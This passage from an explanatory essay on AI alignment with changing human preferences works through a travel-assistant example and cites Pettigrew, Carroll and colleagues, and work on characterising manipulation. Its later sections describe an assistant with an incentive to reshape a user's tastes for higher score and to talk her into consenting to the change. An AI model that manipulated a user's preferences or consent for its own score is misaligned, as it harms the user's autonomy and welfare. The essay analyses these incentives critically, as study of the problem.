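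Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights are separate from the utilities. Bob's horror at becoming a conspiracy theorist may already include his view of how much a contented conspiracy theorist's opinion should count. Giving that later self extra weight would then overrule a judgment Bob has already made.

Another objection, which Pettigrew takes from Hild, is that the recommendation can depend on how finely the analyst describes the outcomes. Two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film that is either a biopic or a political drama. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura gives a biopic 3 and a drama −5, and is 75% sure that the film is a biopic. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure that it is a drama. The film's expected utility is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 for each of them, so they should go if they average their expected utilities. But if they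 first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds come to (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should stay at home.

Pettigrew admits that his own theory has this problem, since a person's later selves can differ from her present self in both beliefs and tastes. He argues that he can deal with it. In an influence diagram, the problem means that splitting one value of a chance node into two could change the recommendation, even when all the probabilities are consistent.

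### Preferences about preferences

Alice may also have preferences about which type to be. She might enjoy reality television but wish she enjoyed Handel. A natural proposal is to let these second-order preferences decide which first-order preferences to serve. Pettigrew attributes a similar proposal to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, and describes a version that weights each possible utility function by how much the person wants to have it.

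Suppose outdoor Alice would like to be more of a culture type, and gives a weight of 0.3 to the outdoor numbers and 0.7 to the culture numbers. For her next trip, Beach scores 0.3 × 76 + 0.7 × 28 = 42.4 and City scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71. The assistant should book City, even though she would enjoy the beach more now. This seems right if she has thought about it and wants to change. Her wish to change also gives the assistant a reason to change her preferences that doesn't come from its own score.

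But second-order preferences can change together with first-order ones. If outdoor Alice wants to stay an outdoor type and culture Alice would want to stay a culture type, their second-order preferences don't settle which type to serve, and the assistant would have to ask about third-order preferences. The assistant also does badly if each type would rather be the other, and so gives weight 0.7 to the other type's preferences and 0.3 to its own. The assistant books City for outdoor Alice, who values it at 50. If she then becomes a culture type, it books Beach, which has a weighted value of 61.6 against 59 for City, but which she now values at only 28.

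Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order preferences should always take priority. If Alice likes beaches but wishes that she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. According to Carroll and colleagues, however, the economist David George argued in 2001 that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that second-order preferences can still be used to judge welfare as long as the two don't change together. The proposal would therefore help in some cases, and the assistant could find out which by asking clients about both kinds of preference before and after a trip.

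In a dynamic-reward MDP, the designer would have to make each reward function score changes in θ as well as actions. Carroll and colleagues' version doesn't do this explicitly, but they suggest it as an extension.

### Judging how the change came about

None of these calculations depends on how Alice came to change, though most people would treat a trip that taught her something differently from a deceptive advertisement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she is energetic. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so the two problems are mathematically identical. Many people would accept the nudge for Diana and reject the conspiracy theories for Bob, but no rule that uses only the numbers and probabilities can treat the two cases differently.

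Recent work focuses more on how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so a system that aims to satisfy their preferences at a given moment helps to shape those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a similar view by Kanwal and Tran, who see alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". For Alice, this would mean setting rules for how the assistant may change her type, as well as choosing which type to serve. Those rules would still require a test of which changes are acceptable.

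*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that comes from considering all the available information could reasonably count as legitimate. But if Alice starts to choose cities, she may have thought carefully about both kinds of holiday, or she may be tired and picking whatever is at the top of the list. Her bookings would look the same either way, so the assistant would need evidence about why she made them. According to the paper, methods for finding out how different people change are still needed.

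More specific tests come from Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, who describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For a plan of eight city trips under real-time evaluation, the tests give these results:

- Incentive: the assistant gains 2 points by changing Alice's type.
- Intent: if city trips couldn't change her, the assistant would book beaches, so it books cities because of the change.
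- Covertness: this depends on whether Alice knows what the trips are likely to do to her and why the assistant chose them.
- Harm: by the outdoor numbers, each city trip leaves her 26 points worse off than a beach trip would. By the culture numbers, it leaves her 52 points better off.

The test for harm raises the original question again, because the answer depends on which type's preferences we use to judge harm. The tests for intent and covertness avoid this problem, so they are more useful here. They can also distinguish this plan from a city trip that the assistant books only because of rain at the beach, even if both trips change Alice in the same way.

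A designer could build such a test into the score by counting Alice's new preferences only if she knowingly agreed to the change beforehand. If she refused, the assistant would judge every trip by the outdoor numbers and book beaches. But over n trips, her agreement would be worth 4n − 30 points to the assistant, which is 10 points for ten trips and 370 for a hundred. The influence diagram would have a path from what the assistant tells her, through her consent, to its score, so the assistant would have an instrumental control incentive to talk her into agreeing. Someone who gains nothing from her answer should therefore explain the change and ask for her consent.
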